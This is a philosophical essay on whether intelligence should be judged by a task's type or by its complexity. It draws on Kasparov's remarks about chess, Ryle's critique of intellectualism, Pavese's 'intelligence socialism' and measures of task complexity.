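# Judging intelligence by a task's complexity or by its type, and whether people overrate intellectual difficulty

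## Two ways to judge whether behaviour is intelligent

Most people see reciting the moves of a chess game from memory as a sign of intelligence, but not making a cup of tea. Garry Kasparov, the Russian grandmaster who became world champion in 1985, could recite games on demand. Chess Daily News' *Kasparov's mind always a marvel* describes a news conference during his title match with Viswanathan Anand where he rattled off moves from the game the two had just played, and the audience laughed nervously. Someone who fills a kettle, finds a clean cup and stops pouring in time gets no such reaction, although she has also carried out a sequence of steps in a workable order, while handling hot water and dealing with whatever state the kitchen was in.

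The reaction reflects a habit of judging behaviour by the type of task. Language, mathematics and chess count as intelligent, and manual or household work as lesser. Chess has long had a privileged place among intellectual activities. *Gary K.Kasparov*, an article from about 1990 on the chess computer Deep Thought, quotes Goethe's description of the game as "the touchstone of the intellect". Demis Hassabis, a strong junior player who went on to found the AI company DeepMind, wrote in his 2017 review of Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* that, because of this standing, leading computer scientists had for decades expected a competent chess program to overtake people at everything else soon afterwards. Geography probably influenced the choice of game too. Kasparov told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (Conversations with Tyler, 2017) that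 the founders of computer science knew little or nothing of Go and shogi, which people played in other parts of the world.

People who object to this habit tend to make two claims at once. The first, the complexity standard, is that intelligence should be judged by how complex a task is, whatever its type. The second, the misjudgement claim, is that people overrate the difficulty of intellectual feats and underrate the difficulty of everyday action. A remark credited to Kasparov, that people are too impressed by recalling chess games and not impressed enough by making tea, combines the two so that they seem like one claim, but either could be true without the other.

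A person could estimate difficulty perfectly and still not know which tasks show more intelligence. She might know that few adults could recite a forty-move game, that nearly all can make tea, and how many weeks an apprentice needs to learn to hang a door. She couldn't work out from this whether hanging a door shows less intelligence than solving an equally complex equation. If the complexity standard is right, she would be wrong to rank the equation higher merely because it is mathematics, even though she had judged the difficulty of both tasks correctly.

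Suppose instead that intelligence belongs above all to abstract thought, so that task type is the right criterion. People might still be badly mistaken about how much effort chess recall takes for a grandmaster, or how much coordination making tea requires. Correcting them would change their estimates of difficulty but not their ranking, because making tea would still not be an intellectual activity even if it was harder than they had supposed.

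The claims look inseparable if we assume that we rank tasks by type *because* we misjudge how demanding they are, an assumption people seldom state. It may be true, but it is a causal hypothesis and needs its own evidence. Someone could look down on manual work for reasons of class or pay while judging its difficulty accurately.

The two claims also require different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test the misjudgement claim fairly directly, at least in principle, by asking people how difficult various tasks are and comparing the answers with how often others fail at those tasks or how long they take to learn them. The claim has two halves, and one could be false even if the other is true. No such test could settle whether the complexity standard is right, because the standard is partly a proposal about how we should use the word "intelligent". Facts are still relevant to it, such as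 whether people who do well at complex tasks of one type also do well at complex tasks of another.

On a more deflationary view, whether we call behaviour intelligent may depend as much on the observer as on the behaviour. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) recalls that Alan Turing described intelligence as an "emotional rather than mathematical" idea. In 1948 he proposed a chess test with a machine and "a rather poor" human player as the contestants, and on one reading this test depends mainly on the human judge. If that is right, the claim that people misjudge difficulty matters more than it first appears, because a judge with a distorted sense of difficulty will apply the word "intelligent" in a distorted way.

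### Type, complexity and difficulty

Much of the confusion comes from using three terms interchangeably. *Task type* is the kind of activity, such as a language, mathematical or manual task. *Task complexity* is how many parts, relations and changing conditions the performer must handle, though researchers have proposed several formal measures that do not always agree. *Task difficulty* is how likely a given performer is to fail, or how much effort or learning that performer needs to succeed.

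Tasks of the same type can differ widely in complexity. Noughts and crosses and chess are both board games, but a child can work out noughts and crosses completely in an afternoon. Knocking in a nail and building a curved staircase are both carpentry. Anyone who ranks board games above carpentry purely by type has to rank building the staircase below playing noughts and crosses, which hardly anyone would do on reflection. This is some reason to think that complexity already influences ordinary judgements, even among people who would say they go by type.

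Complexity is also different from difficulty. Most people can't memorise a hundred random digits without training, but the task has a simple structure because the digits are unrelated, nothing changes while the learner works, and each step is the same. Lifting a very heavy weight takes some technique, but most people who fail do so because they lack the muscle, and keeping track of things would not help them. Crossing a busy room is more complex, because the walker has to follow several moving people, guess where they are going, avoid the chairs and revise the route every second or so, yet most adults do this while holding a conversation.

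That is true of most adults, but difficulty depends on who is doing the task. A toddler finds the busy room hard, and so may someone recovering from a stroke, while a trained memory performer finds the digits manageable. Arguments about intelligence often go wrong because people change partway through whose difficulty they are talking about. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives an example. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, had cited psychological studies to show that chess involves reasoning, search and complex processes of perception and memory. Chollet agrees, but adds "in humans". A program can arrive at the same moves in a different way, so chess doesn't necessarily require the abilities people use to play it.

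This is awkward for the complexity standard, because complexity may depend on the performer as well. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov gives the usual figures for the size of the game, 10<sup>40</sup> legal positions and 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, and admits to using such numbers to impress people "in a largely irrelevant mathematical way". The numbers matter to programmers, who must find some way around them. A human player never meets most of those positions, and Kasparov argues that the player mainly needs to judge a small handful of moves correctly. So the same game can look astronomically complex or fairly compact, depending on whether one counts everything the rules allow or only what the player has to deal with. The definition above counts only what the task "requires the performer to handle", which makes complexity harder to judge from the task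 alone.

A healthy adult who calls tea-making easy is right if she means that she will seldom fail and will hardly notice the effort. The claim that people underrate the task must therefore refer to some other mistake. They may miss how complex it is because they no longer notice the complexity after so much practice, or they may forget how difficult it would be for someone or something else, such as a small child or a robot. Evidence that people make one of these mistakes is not automatically evidence that they make the other.

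### What Kasparov said

The remark about tea has no known dated source. It doesn't appear in Kasparov's 2010 essay or in his 2017 conversation with Hassabis, which Talks at Google released as a podcast, although both cover related topics. It may be a paraphrase that came to be treated as a quotation, or he may have said it when nobody was recording his words. His verifiable statements are less tidy but more interesting, and they are safer to rely on.

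Kasparov was modest about his memory. In his 2010 essay, he writes that after he won the title at twenty-two, journalists asked how many moves ahead he saw and how many games he remembered, and his answers disappointed them. His memory was "good, but hardly photographic". He also plays down long calculation. In a 1999 game against Veselin Topalov he visualised the winning position fifteen moves ahead, which he calls an unusual feat, but later analysis showed that he had missed a shorter win. These remarks are about the closest his documented words come to saying that people overrate intellectual feats. His point is that outsiders focus on the spectacular part of chess, which doesn't decide most games, though he does not say that this part is easy.

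Kasparov has repeatedly denied that chess skill is a sign of general intelligence. In the 2010 essay, he calls this "an incorrect assumption in my view, as pleasant as it might be". In a passage from *Deep Thinking* that Seliger reproduces in *Briefly noted*, he describes the connections between the two as "weak at best". Information Age's *Kasparov and AI* reports that he told a London conference that an aptitude for playing chess is not much more than an aptitude for playing chess. He also said that the link suggested by Alfred Binet, a pioneer of intelligence testing, was flattering but untrue.

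I think these statements can be read as supporting the complexity standard, but only because he also praises chess for demanding "high performance from so many of the brain's functions".

 

He considers chess both difficult and complex. He complains that excelling at it reveals little about a person's other abilities, and this complaint would apply whether we judged intelligence by a task's complexity or by its type.

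The closest documented statement to the tea remark comes from an interview Kasparov gave to the journalist Damir Marusic for *The Washington Post* in 2026. He said that the things "we think of as hard", including computation and chess, turn out to be relatively easy for machines, while "the stuff a toddler does effortlessly", such as walking or picking up an object, is extraordinarily difficult to automate. He offered this as an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines mastered some tasks adults find hard before tasks a small child finds easy. The English wording comes from excerpts in Friedel's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026), which do not mark who is speaking. The attribution to Kasparov comes from a Greek version of the interview that labels the speakers, Skai.gr's *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026).

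The sentence supports less than the tea remark would. It changes performers partway through, since chess is hard for people and easy for machines, while walking is easy for toddlers and hard for engineers to reproduce. All of that can be true without anybody having misjudged anything. The misjudgement claim also requires that whatever is hard to automate is complex, and that people fail to notice the complexity. Kasparov hinted at a reason for the second assumption in the conversation with Hassabis, where he spoke of "things that we do without knowing how we do them". But his own example doesn't fit the usual division between types of task. When an audience member asked how a grandmaster narrows a position down to one or two candidate moves, he replied that he simply knew, without knowing how. Chess masters apparently can't explain some of their own thinking any better than people can explain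 how they walk.

Kasparov also doesn't apply the complexity standard to machines. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, handled a task as complex as championship chess, but in the 2010 essay he calls it intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is. He conceded to Cowen that Deep Blue would qualify if one defined intelligence by output. He objected to its method, brute calculation at up to 200 million positions a second. Judging intelligence by how a problem is solved is a third standard, separate from the problem's complexity or type. The Independent's *It doesn't matter if Kasparov loses swing in its step*, published during the 1997 match, made a similar argument against the grandmasters who had found the machine's play "almost human", and accused them of falling for a confidence trick.

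A defender of the complexity standard can accept some of this by giving a performer credit only for complexity it handles itself. Chollet describes an engineer who works out the answer to an intelligence-test item and writes it into a program. The program then produces the right answer, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. It is less clear that this requirement disqualifies Deep Blue, since its programmers did not work out its moves in advance and could not have played them.

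Kasparov told Cowen he hoped machines would take over the "more menial aspects of cognition" and free people for curiosity, creativity, beauty and joy. Sorting mental work into menial and elevated parts again ranks it by type, even if the calculation that once made chess look impressive now counts as menial.

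## Arguments for and against ranking kinds of skill

In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) complained that philosophers and laymen treat intellectual operations as the core of mental life. By these he meant theorising, or thinking that aims at knowledge of truths, with mathematics and the natural sciences as its model achievements. He opposed the view, which he called the intellectualist legend, that anything else a person does is intelligent only if theorising guides it. On this view, a chef has to recite the recipe to himself before he cooks, and a chess player has to run over the relevant rules and maxims before he moves.

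Ryle's main objection is that this leads to a regress. Considering a maxim is itself something a person can do intelligently or stupidly. A man about to swim out to someone who is drowning would be thinking stupidly if he called to mind a cooking recipe. If every intelligent act needs an intelligent act of thinking before it, that act needs another, and nobody could ever begin. The regress also arises when the person applies the maxim, because a general rule can't cover every detail of a situation. A soldier may endorse all of Clausewitz's principles and still be a poor general. Ryle adds that practice often comes before the theory of it. People reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning, and a wit usually can't explain how to make good jokes.

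Ryle concludes that what separates sensible from silly operations is "not their parentage but their procedure", and that we cannot define "intelligent" in terms of "intellectual". By procedure he means a person's readiness to notice and correct lapses, build on successes and learn from others. We don't call a well-regulated clock or a trained circus seal intelligent, however well it performs, because neither applies a standard to what it is doing. A clown who trips on purpose, at the right moment and after much rehearsal, does apply one, even if his fall looks just like a clumsy man's. Ryle therefore judges behaviour by how it is done, as Kasparov did when he objected to Deep Blue. But Kasparov meant a hidden method of calculation, while Ryle means something an attentive spectator could notice by watching for long enough.

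The regress rules out one definition of intelligence, but it doesn't show that carpentry takes as much intelligence as mathematics. Someone could agree that people can theorise well without theorising beforehand, and still regard theorising as the most intelligent thing people do. Ryle would have resisted this, since he thought of theorising as one practice among others. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, he compares thinking with fencing and skating, which people can also do well or badly. But people can do almost anything well or badly, so the comparison doesn't settle whether some activities demand more intelligence than others.

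### Elitism and socialism about skill

Carlotta Pavese, in *Intelligence Socialism*, addresses that remaining question and names the two sides. Elitists hold that theoretical and intellectual skills have a privileged connection to intelligence, while socialists deny any such principled difference. She chose the political label because she thinks the dispute affects how fairly we treat people. If intelligence is worth something, and we credit mathematicians with more of it than carpenters for no good reason, we overvalue some people and undervalue others.

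Pavese thinks elitism is widespread, from the philosophy of Plato and Aristotle to the content of intelligence tests. Web rankings of the most intelligent people list chess players and scientists but no outstanding athletes or artisans. She also claims that people readily conclude that a maths genius is a genius, but not that a soccer genius is one. She cites no survey for this, though it is easy to believe.

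Pavese defines a skill as an ability that corresponds to an area of learned expertise, so soccer counts and moving one's thumb does not. She compares people only at the level of experts. A skill is *theoretical* if it aims at truth or knowledge and *practical* if it aims at something else, such as winning or making a table. It is *intellectual* if a person can exercise it by thinking alone and *embodied* if it requires muscles under voluntary control. A skill can be practical but intellectual, like chess, since players aim to win and can play without touching a board. It can also be theoretical but embodied, like making an assertion in speech or calculating with an abacus. Elitists, as Pavese understands them, rank any skill that is theoretical or intellectual above skills that are both practical and embodied, like carpentry and tennis.

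This grouping is awkward for the elitist. Chess doesn't aim at truth, and speech needs the tongue and lips, so neither aiming at truth nor independence from the body explains why both outrank carpentry. Chess and speech must share something else, and most arguments for elitism amount to suggestions about what it is.

Both views have a strong and a moderate form. A strong elitist says that only the favoured skills are intelligent. A moderate elitist grants that carpentry takes intelligence but says that the favoured skills are especially intelligent. Pavese calls the denial of strong elitism "moderate socialism" and the denial of moderate elitism "strong socialism", so strong socialism is the more ambitious claim. Because it concerns what is possible in principle, it would not be refuted if athletes turned out to be less inventive than mathematicians because coaches teach mostly by imitation.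 Athletes with different training might be just as inventive. This is a fair point about training, but it makes the view hard to refute by observing how athletes and mathematicians actually perform.

### From skilled behaviour to its causes

Pavese's case for moderate socialism draws on an account of intelligence that refers only to behaviour. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, wanted a notion that psychologists, biologists and AI researchers could share, so he left out anything that would favour one species, living things over machines, or one kind of internal mechanism. On his account an intelligent system is one that, often enough, behaves in ways that are

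- general, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, or able to change appropriately when circumstances are new, altered or uncertain;
- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, or able to change appropriately in light of past dealings with the world.

Pavese treats generality as one kind of flexibility and works with the other three features. She argues that expert behaviour has all three, whichever group the skill belongs to. A high jumper has a goal that fixes what counts as success. Competition climbers get little time to inspect a wall they have never seen. Across several cultures, more skilled potters are also more likely to succeed with new shapes and techniques. Experts also keep learning. A 1959 study of industrial cigar rollers found that workers were still getting faster after seven years and more than ten million cigars. This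 example is slightly odd, because Pavese elsewhere contrasts intelligence with the repetitiveness of an assembly line. The study is better evidence that embodied skills keep improving than that they are flexible.

A strong elitist could also require the behaviour to be intellectual. Pavese answers that this assumes what the elitist needs to prove, which seems right. But moderate socialism is a modest conclusion. Pavese borrows a comparison from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who pointed out that we can think of intelligence as like money, which most people have some of, or as like wealth, which only people with more than the average have. Her argument shows that the carpenter has intelligence in the first sense. An elitist can accept this and still think that mathematicians are the ones who have it in the second.

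Pavese also claims more support from Coelho Mollo than he gives. She lists him among writers who treat such features as jointly sufficient for intelligence, but he describes them as symptoms and says he isn't looking for necessary and sufficient conditions. He also applies them to whole systems, and says that a system that behaves appropriately in only one kind of task isn't intelligent. His examples are Deep Blue and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which he says may be rational within a narrow domain without being intelligent. If Pavese had kept generality as a separate requirement, mastery of a single skill would not have been enough. Chess would then fail along with carpentry, so this doesn't help the elitist, but it does suggest that the account fits people better than the separate things they can do.

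Pavese argues from moderate to strong socialism using David Hume's principle that "the same effect never arises but from the same cause". If the performances of carpenters and mathematicians share these features, we should expect their mental causes to be similar.

The standard counterexample is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It answers every possible input by looking up a sensible response in a gigantic table. Its behaviour would be indistinguishable from a person's, but Block thought it clearly wouldn't be intelligent. Pavese replies that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that Hume's principle only has to hold given those laws. Coelho Mollo agrees that the machine is impossible, but the counterexample worries him less anyway, because he offers only a working test and expects such tests to fail in contrived cases. His position is easier to defend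 because he doesn't use the test to infer what is going on inside the machine.

Real machines are a bigger problem for Pavese than imaginary ones. Deep Blue and a grandmaster could choose the same move by very different means without breaking any law of nature. Coelho Mollo considers it very plausible that different mechanisms can produce intelligence, and he designed his account to allow for this. Pavese relies on that account for the first half of her case, but the possibility it allows could undermine the second half.

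She could answer that she is comparing people with people, and that one human brain probably works much like another. That is reasonable, but it makes Hume's principle a rule of thumb that we have to check case by case. The shared features are also very broad. If a carpenter and a mathematician both learn from their mistakes, presumably both have some capacity for learning, but we can't tell from this how much each relies on, say, abstract reasoning. Defenders of strong socialism need an answer to that, because moderate elitists already accept that both skills involve intelligence and are arguing about the amount.

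### What might make intellectual skill special

Besides drawing on Hume, Pavese goes through the mental capacities that elitists might appeal to. For each one, she argues either that embodied skills also use it or that having more of it doesn't mean being more intelligent.

Thinking is an obvious candidate for what distinguishes intellectual skills, since playing chess consists in thinking and playing tennis does not. But tennis might still depend on thinking of some kind. Besides thinking about what is true, Aristotle recognised a productive kind, about how to make things. To show that every skill involves something like this, Pavese turns to *generativity*, the capacity to produce an unlimited number of results from a limited stock of elements. Philosophers have long regarded it as a mark of thought, because a person with finitely many concepts can form endlessly many thoughts. A common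 explanation is that thoughts have a hierarchical structure, with parts nested inside larger parts, as a clause is nested in a sentence. On this explanation, the hierarchy comes from recursion, which means that a rule can apply again to its own output.

Embodied skills are also generative. Dancers build new sequences from a basic set of moves, and carpenters build new objects with a basic set of tools and operations. Researchers have found hierarchies in embodied skills, too. Maria Esipova's analysis of weightlifting divides a deadlift repetition into movements such as knee and hip extension. Repetitions make up sets, sets make up sessions, and sessions make up training cycles that can last for years. Pavese represents even making coffee as a tree of steps and sub-steps. She infers that thinking, or something very much like it, plays a part in every skill.

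This does make it hard to regard embodied skill as a store of fixed routines, since a carpenter can build a cupboard unlike any she has built before. But it is doubtful that we can infer how a person's mind works from the structure of her actions. A washing machine's programme could also be drawn as a tree, with filling, turning and draining inside each rinse and several rinses inside the full cycle, and this wouldn't show that the machine thinks. The upper levels of the deadlift hierarchy may exist only in a coach's training plan. Pavese carefully distinguishes hierarchy from recursion, but she still treats hierarchy as grounds for positing recursion. A fixed set of rules can generate a tree with a limited number of levels even if no rule applies to its own output. Making coffee, for example, has several steps, but none of them is itself making coffee.

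Coelho Mollo suggests that tree-like representations are less powerful than language-like ones, though they may be enough for activities of limited generality, such as finding one's way around. An elitist could therefore accept that carpenters and mathematicians both use hierarchies but argue that mathematicians use the more powerful kind. Whether real carpenters use a less powerful kind is an empirical question, which we can't settle by drawing a tree diagram of what they do.

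Elitists may reply that what matters is *conscious* thinking, which guides intellectual work but interferes with bodily skill. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that "a practical skill is destroyed by reflection on how one practices it". Pavese's counterexample is the high jumper Dick Fosbury. In the early 1960s most jumpers used the straddle, facing the bar and twisting over it. Fosbury kept knocking the bar off with his legs, and in 1963 he was struggling to clear the minimum height for high-school meetings. He realised that he could raise his legs more easily if he went over backwards, with his centre of mass passing below the bar, and he worked out a faster run-up for this. In 1968 he won the Olympic title with the technique, now called the Fosbury flop. According to Pavese, years of conscious reasoning about his body and the existing techniques made this possible.

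Fosbury's example is good evidence against the claim that reflection always harms bodily skill. It is weaker evidence that bodily skill is itself intelligent, because his reasoning came before the jump. If we call the jump intelligent because he planned it, we are judging it by what came before it, which Ryle told us not to do. An elitist might add that reasoning about a centre of mass is mechanics, a theoretical subject, which Fosbury then applied to athletics.

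Pavese sees the first of these problems and argues that conscious thought is needed during performance too. A tennis player meets a new opponent on a different surface in different weather, and no store of automatic responses could cover every combination. Conscious reasoning can draw on everything a person knows and adapt as the situation changes. According to Pavese, cognitive scientists widely believe that nothing else in the mind is as flexible. So experts, who cope with new situations, must reason consciously at least some of the time.

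That argument fails if automatic processes are more flexible than she assumes, and Ellen Fridland, in *Longer, Smaller, Faster Stronger*, gives some reason to think so. With practice, people combine separate movements into chunks, familiar groups that they store and carry out as single units. Fridland describes one process that joins movements together and another that divides long sequences into shorter sets. She argues that the dividing process remains controlled and cognitive even in actions that have become automatic. If she is right, a skilled movement can be automatic without being mindless, and a tennis player may not need conscious reasoning to deal with an unfamiliar serve. Fridland also points out that it would be strange to call a beginner, who has to think about every step, more intelligent than an expert.

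Pavese's stronger reply is that much intellectual work also happens outside conscious control. She describes an imaginary mathematician who thinks hard about a problem, sets it aside, and finds the next day that the solution has come to her and only needs checking. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported a grandmaster's remark that, under extreme time pressure, his arm sometimes made a move before he had taken in the position. If loss of conscious control made a performance less intelligent, some of the best chess would also rank lower.

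Another argument for elitism is that intellectual skills involve more knowledge. Experimental work with H.M., a patient who could no longer form new memories of facts or events after brain surgery, once seemed to be good evidence for this. Over ten trials, he still got better at tracing a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Many scientists concluded that people can acquire motor skills without knowing facts about the activity. Stanley and Krakauer (2013) dispute this in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*. They distinguish *motor acuity*, the precision of a movement, from skill, which also includes choosing the right movement. In their view, choosing requires factual knowledge even if acuity may not, and H.M. improved his acuity without acquiring a skill. Pavese argues similarly and adds that someone had to remind H.M. of basic facts about the task before he could start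 each trial.

The reminders show that H.M. needed some knowledge, but not that tracing a star takes as much knowledge as proving a theorem. Pavese therefore goes too far when she concludes that the evidence supports no difference between the two kinds of skill in the knowledge they need. She has a stronger case when she rejects the idea that a skill needs less knowledge merely because it uses the limbs. The success of bodily actions depends on conditions outside the body, and a carpenter who knows nothing about wood won't accomplish much.

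Of the proposed differences, Pavese finds it hardest to deny that theoretical and intellectual skills have more abstract subject matter. She notes that abstract concepts also help craftsmen. In simulations of early stone toolmaking, learners did better once they had the concept of a platform edge, and adze makers in Irian Jaya use a large technical vocabulary for the parts of a tool and the types of stone. But her main reply is that abstraction makes problems simpler. Someone who ignores most of the details has less to compute than someone who deals with a concrete situation in full, and it isn't clear why simplifying should be more intelligent.

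This clever reversal fits the complexity standard well, but it overlooks the work of finding the right abstraction. Algebra saves effort once a student has learned it, but people took a very long time to invent it, and recognising which details of a problem can be ignored is often the difficult part. An elitist could rebuild the argument around that ability. A socialist would then ask whether a good carpenter, who has to see which irregularities in a plank matter, is doing the same thing.

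Some elitists argue that intellectual achievements are purer, because strength and wind can decide a physical performance. Pavese answers that sleep, mood, diet and brain metabolism also affect mathematicians. Others argue that because only people have language, human intelligence must show itself most in language and the skills that grow out of it. Pavese responds that people are also exceptional at skills they share with animals. Apes, dolphins and birds use tools, but human tools are far more varied, and each generation improves on those of the last. She makes a similar case for long-distance running, where training matters more than in sprinting.

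Pavese's reply depends heavily on her definition of skill. If an ability counts as a skill only when it is learned and open to cultural improvement, the species that teaches most will probably be best at skills of every type. The elitist can also ask why human toolmaking improves from one generation to the next. If spoken instruction is a large part of the explanation, that improvement depends heavily on language. Pavese's reply still defeats the inference from "only people do this" to "this is the most intelligent thing people do", but it doesn't show that language and toolmaking contribute equally.

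### Is the dispute about a word?

In *The concept of intelligence*, Hand (2007) analyses ordinary usage, finds serious problems in Ryle's account, and argues that to be intelligent is to have an aptitude for theory-intensive activities. As Pavese reports his position, anyone who calls other activities intelligent is talking about something else. The word's origin in the Latin *intelligere*, to understand, gives this some support. If Hand is right, elitists and socialists may disagree only about vocabulary, since one side has a word for excellence in theory, the other wants a word for learned excellence in general, and both kinds of excellence exist.

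Pavese replies that some ways of using a word follow real divisions in nature better than others. If every skill involves the same kinds of cognitive structure, it is arbitrary to apply "intelligent" only to theory. She accepts that the charge of changing the subject applies to Ryle and Dreyfus, because on her reading they call behaviour intelligent while denying that cognition explains it. She thinks her own socialism avoids the charge because she presents embodied skill as highly cognitive.

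The strength of this reply depends on the arguments before it. If they establish that carpenters and mathematicians draw on the same capacities to a similar extent, Hand's usage does look arbitrary. If they establish only a broad likeness, Hand can still use his narrower word to mark a real division. Hand and Pavese may also each be right about a different use of "intelligent". Hand is analysing what makes a *person* intelligent, while Pavese is mostly concerned with performances, and we can call a pass in football intelligent without implying anything about how the player would do at other things.

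Gingell (2007) challenges Hand's analysis in *The concept of intelligence*, a reply published alongside it. He identifies three assumptions behind the analysis: that the ordinary word "intelligence" has a fully general use when applied to people, that this use refers to an aptitude, and that the aptitude is for theorising. He thinks the first may be true but would cause problems for Hand, and he rejects the other two. Gatley (2025) continues the debate in *Education without intelligence*, asking whether people should drop the concept from discussions of education altogether.

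### How far this supports the complexity standard

Pavese describes an argument, popular in some parts of machine learning, that reverses the usual ranking of skill types and puts motor skill on top. Engineers have found it much harder to program a hand to hold an egg without breaking it than to program chess. Motor skills also evolved over millions of years, whereas intellectual skills appeared only in the last 80,000 years or so. On this view, motor skills must therefore be the more intelligent ones. Pavese calls this practical elitism and sets it aside because her target is traditional elitism.

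Practical elitism conflicts with the complexity standard as much as the traditional ranking does, because it would rank picking up an egg above a difficult proof merely for being a motor task. The evolutionary part of the argument is also weak. Evolution has been refining the heart for a very long time too, and nobody thinks pumping blood is intelligent. Moreover, evolution refined walking and grasping, not carpentry or playing the violin, which people have to learn.

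Strong socialism is closer to the complexity standard, but it only rules out ranking skills by type, without requiring that they be ranked by complexity. Pavese treats flexibility and innovation as signs of high intelligence. These overlap with complexity, since changing conditions are part of what makes a task complex, but they aren't the same. A pianist who has drilled an intricate piece until every performance is identical still handles many parts and relations, but by Pavese's criteria those performances show rather little intelligence.

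She does allow for differences of level within each group. Graduate mathematics is harder than first-year mathematics, large Rubik's cubes are harder than small ones, and she accepts that such differences might correspond to differences in intelligence. She also accepts that some embodied skills take less intelligence than some theoretical ones. But her examples show differences in difficulty, and she warns elsewhere that a harder achievement doesn't necessarily require more intelligence, citing the slogan about working smarter and not harder. She writes that considerations of difficulty "cut both ways" only to block an elitist argument. The rabona, a soccer kick in which the kicking leg swings behind the standing leg, is too difficult for most professionals to perform consistently, so elitists can't appeal to difficulty to put mathematics above soccer, though her reply doesn't provide a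 scale for comparing a rabona with a proof.

The tea example shows another limit. Pavese excludes general vision, walking and basic limb movements from skill, because people can develop them but don't acquire them the way they acquire chess. Stanley and Krakauer similarly deny that perceptual discrimination is a skill. Nobody needs lessons to see, and we can't choose what to believe about a table in front of us the way we choose whether to pick up a bow. These distinctions are sensible, but they exclude much of what is hard about making tea, such as recognising a cup among other objects, reaching for it and keeping one's balance while carrying hot water. What remains is a household routine, and most people who follow it aren't experts in Pavese's sense. Her coffee-making diagram suggests that the generativity argument could extend to such routines, but her comparison of experts doesn't suggest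 this.

Ryle would probably have called making tea a habit, and he refused to count habits as intelligent because each performance is "a replica of its predecessors". Huffermann (2024), in *Correcting Ryle's Mistake*, objects that no action exactly replicates an earlier one. In a 1930 study, the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein recorded professional blacksmiths cutting metal with a hammer and chisel. The hammer's path stayed much the same from stroke to stroke, while the angles of the men's joints varied widely. The blacksmiths were solving the same problem with a slightly different combination of movements each time. If habits are like this, making tea involves more adjustment than Ryle's description allows.

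Huffermann concludes that intelligence forms a continuum that includes all animal behaviour, and possibly that of plants and single cells. Coelho Mollo warns against using "intelligence" so broadly, because scientists already have the broader term "cognition" for processes that may occur in very simple organisms, and calling all of them slightly intelligent adds little. Pavese has since moved slightly towards the broader view. In *Skill*, the opening chapter of her book *The Practical Mind* (2026), she still separates skills from habits and instincts, but in a later chapter, *Intellectualisms*, she extends her theory "in a qualified way" to intelligence below the level of the agent, meaning processes within a person that are not things the person does.

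By Coelho Mollo's stricter standard, whether making tea is a sign of intelligence depends on how the person copes when conditions change. Making tea in a stranger's kitchen, where she has to find the cups and work an unfamiliar kettle, is better evidence of intelligence than repeating her usual routine at home.

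## How task complexity can be measured

Judging intelligence by a task's complexity requires a scale that covers both a rabona and a proof without favouring either type of task. Researchers have built several measures of complexity for other purposes, such as explaining errors in reasoning and testing machines. When we apply these measures to chess recall and tea-making, the results depend heavily on what we decide to count.

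### Counting acts and relations

In *Task complexity*, Robert Wood (1986) describes every task by its products, the acts it requires and the information cues that guide those acts. From these he derives three dimensions. *Component complexity* depends on the number of distinct acts and cues, *coordinative complexity* on how they must fit together, for instance in order and timing, and *dynamic complexity* on how much the acts, the cues and the relations between them change during the task. In making tea, filling the kettle, pouring and watching the water level contribute to component complexity, having to boil the water before pouring it to coordinative complexity, and having to cope if somebody has moved the milk to dynamic complexity.

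The scheme does not refer to task type, and we could describe a proof in the same terms. But applying it requires judgment. Because only distinct acts count, one analyst might treat reciting a forty-move chess game as eighty acts, and another as a single act repeated eighty times. The three dimensions can also rank the same tasks differently. Reciting the game may involve more components than making tea, but it has almost no dynamic complexity, because a finished game can't change. Anyone who wants a single ranking must decide how to weight the dimensions.

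*Towards a Dynamic Theory of Enacted Complexity*, a study of 2,428 tasks in a video game project, makes the related criticism that nobody observes task complexity directly, and that measures like Wood's start from an idealised description of the task rather than from what people do when they carry it out. This approach makes sense for a well-scripted laboratory task. It is riskier for household work, which is usually described by something like a recipe, because a recipe leaves out whatever its writer expects the reader to manage unaided.

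In *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, Beckmann and Goode (2017) analysed how well 294 university students controlled simulated systems by adjusting inputs to bring outputs to target values. The four systems differed in how many variables and relationships they had, but these totals were poor indicators of complexity. The largest number of influences on any one output looked more promising. Beckmann and Goode also point out that the same system is a different task depending on whether people have to work out its structure or only steer it. Some people can steer a system tolerably well without understanding it, by repeating whatever brought the outputs closer to their targets and reversing whatever didn't. A good result therefore doesn't show that the performer handled all the complexity an analyst sees in the task.

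Their preferred indicator is based on the idea that complexity lies in what a person has to consider at the same time. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) had already developed this idea in detail. It defines a task's complexity as the number of interacting variables that a person must represent together at the most demanding step, using the least demanding strategy available to humans. If someone chooses a restaurant by how much money she has, the relation has two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion changes how much the money matters, it has three, and if hunger changes the effects of both money and the occasion, it has four.

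A short problem can be hard if its parts have to be worked out together. The sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" contains only easy words, but a reader has to work out who saw, who met and who slept all at once. Counting a boxful of peas takes far more steps, but the counter never has to keep much in mind, so Halford and colleagues treat it as undemanding.

Halford and colleagues put the usual limit for adults at about four variables, and call it a soft limit because estimates vary. As one check, they asked thirty academics and graduate students for the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two factors, fourteen said three and six said four. A three-factor interaction relates three factors to an outcome, which makes four variables. This is only self-report, and they base their estimate mainly on memory and visual-scanning experiments.

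People get past the limit by splitting a problem into steps or by combining several variables into one chunk. Speed relates distance to time, but a driver can read it as a single number on a dial. This saves effort, but she has to unpack the chunk to work out how speed changes when the distance grows and the time shrinks. Experts have more chunks available, so the same problem can be less complex for them. On this measure, reciting a chess game from memory may not be very complex if each move brings the next to mind, and the same may be true of a familiar routine for making tea.

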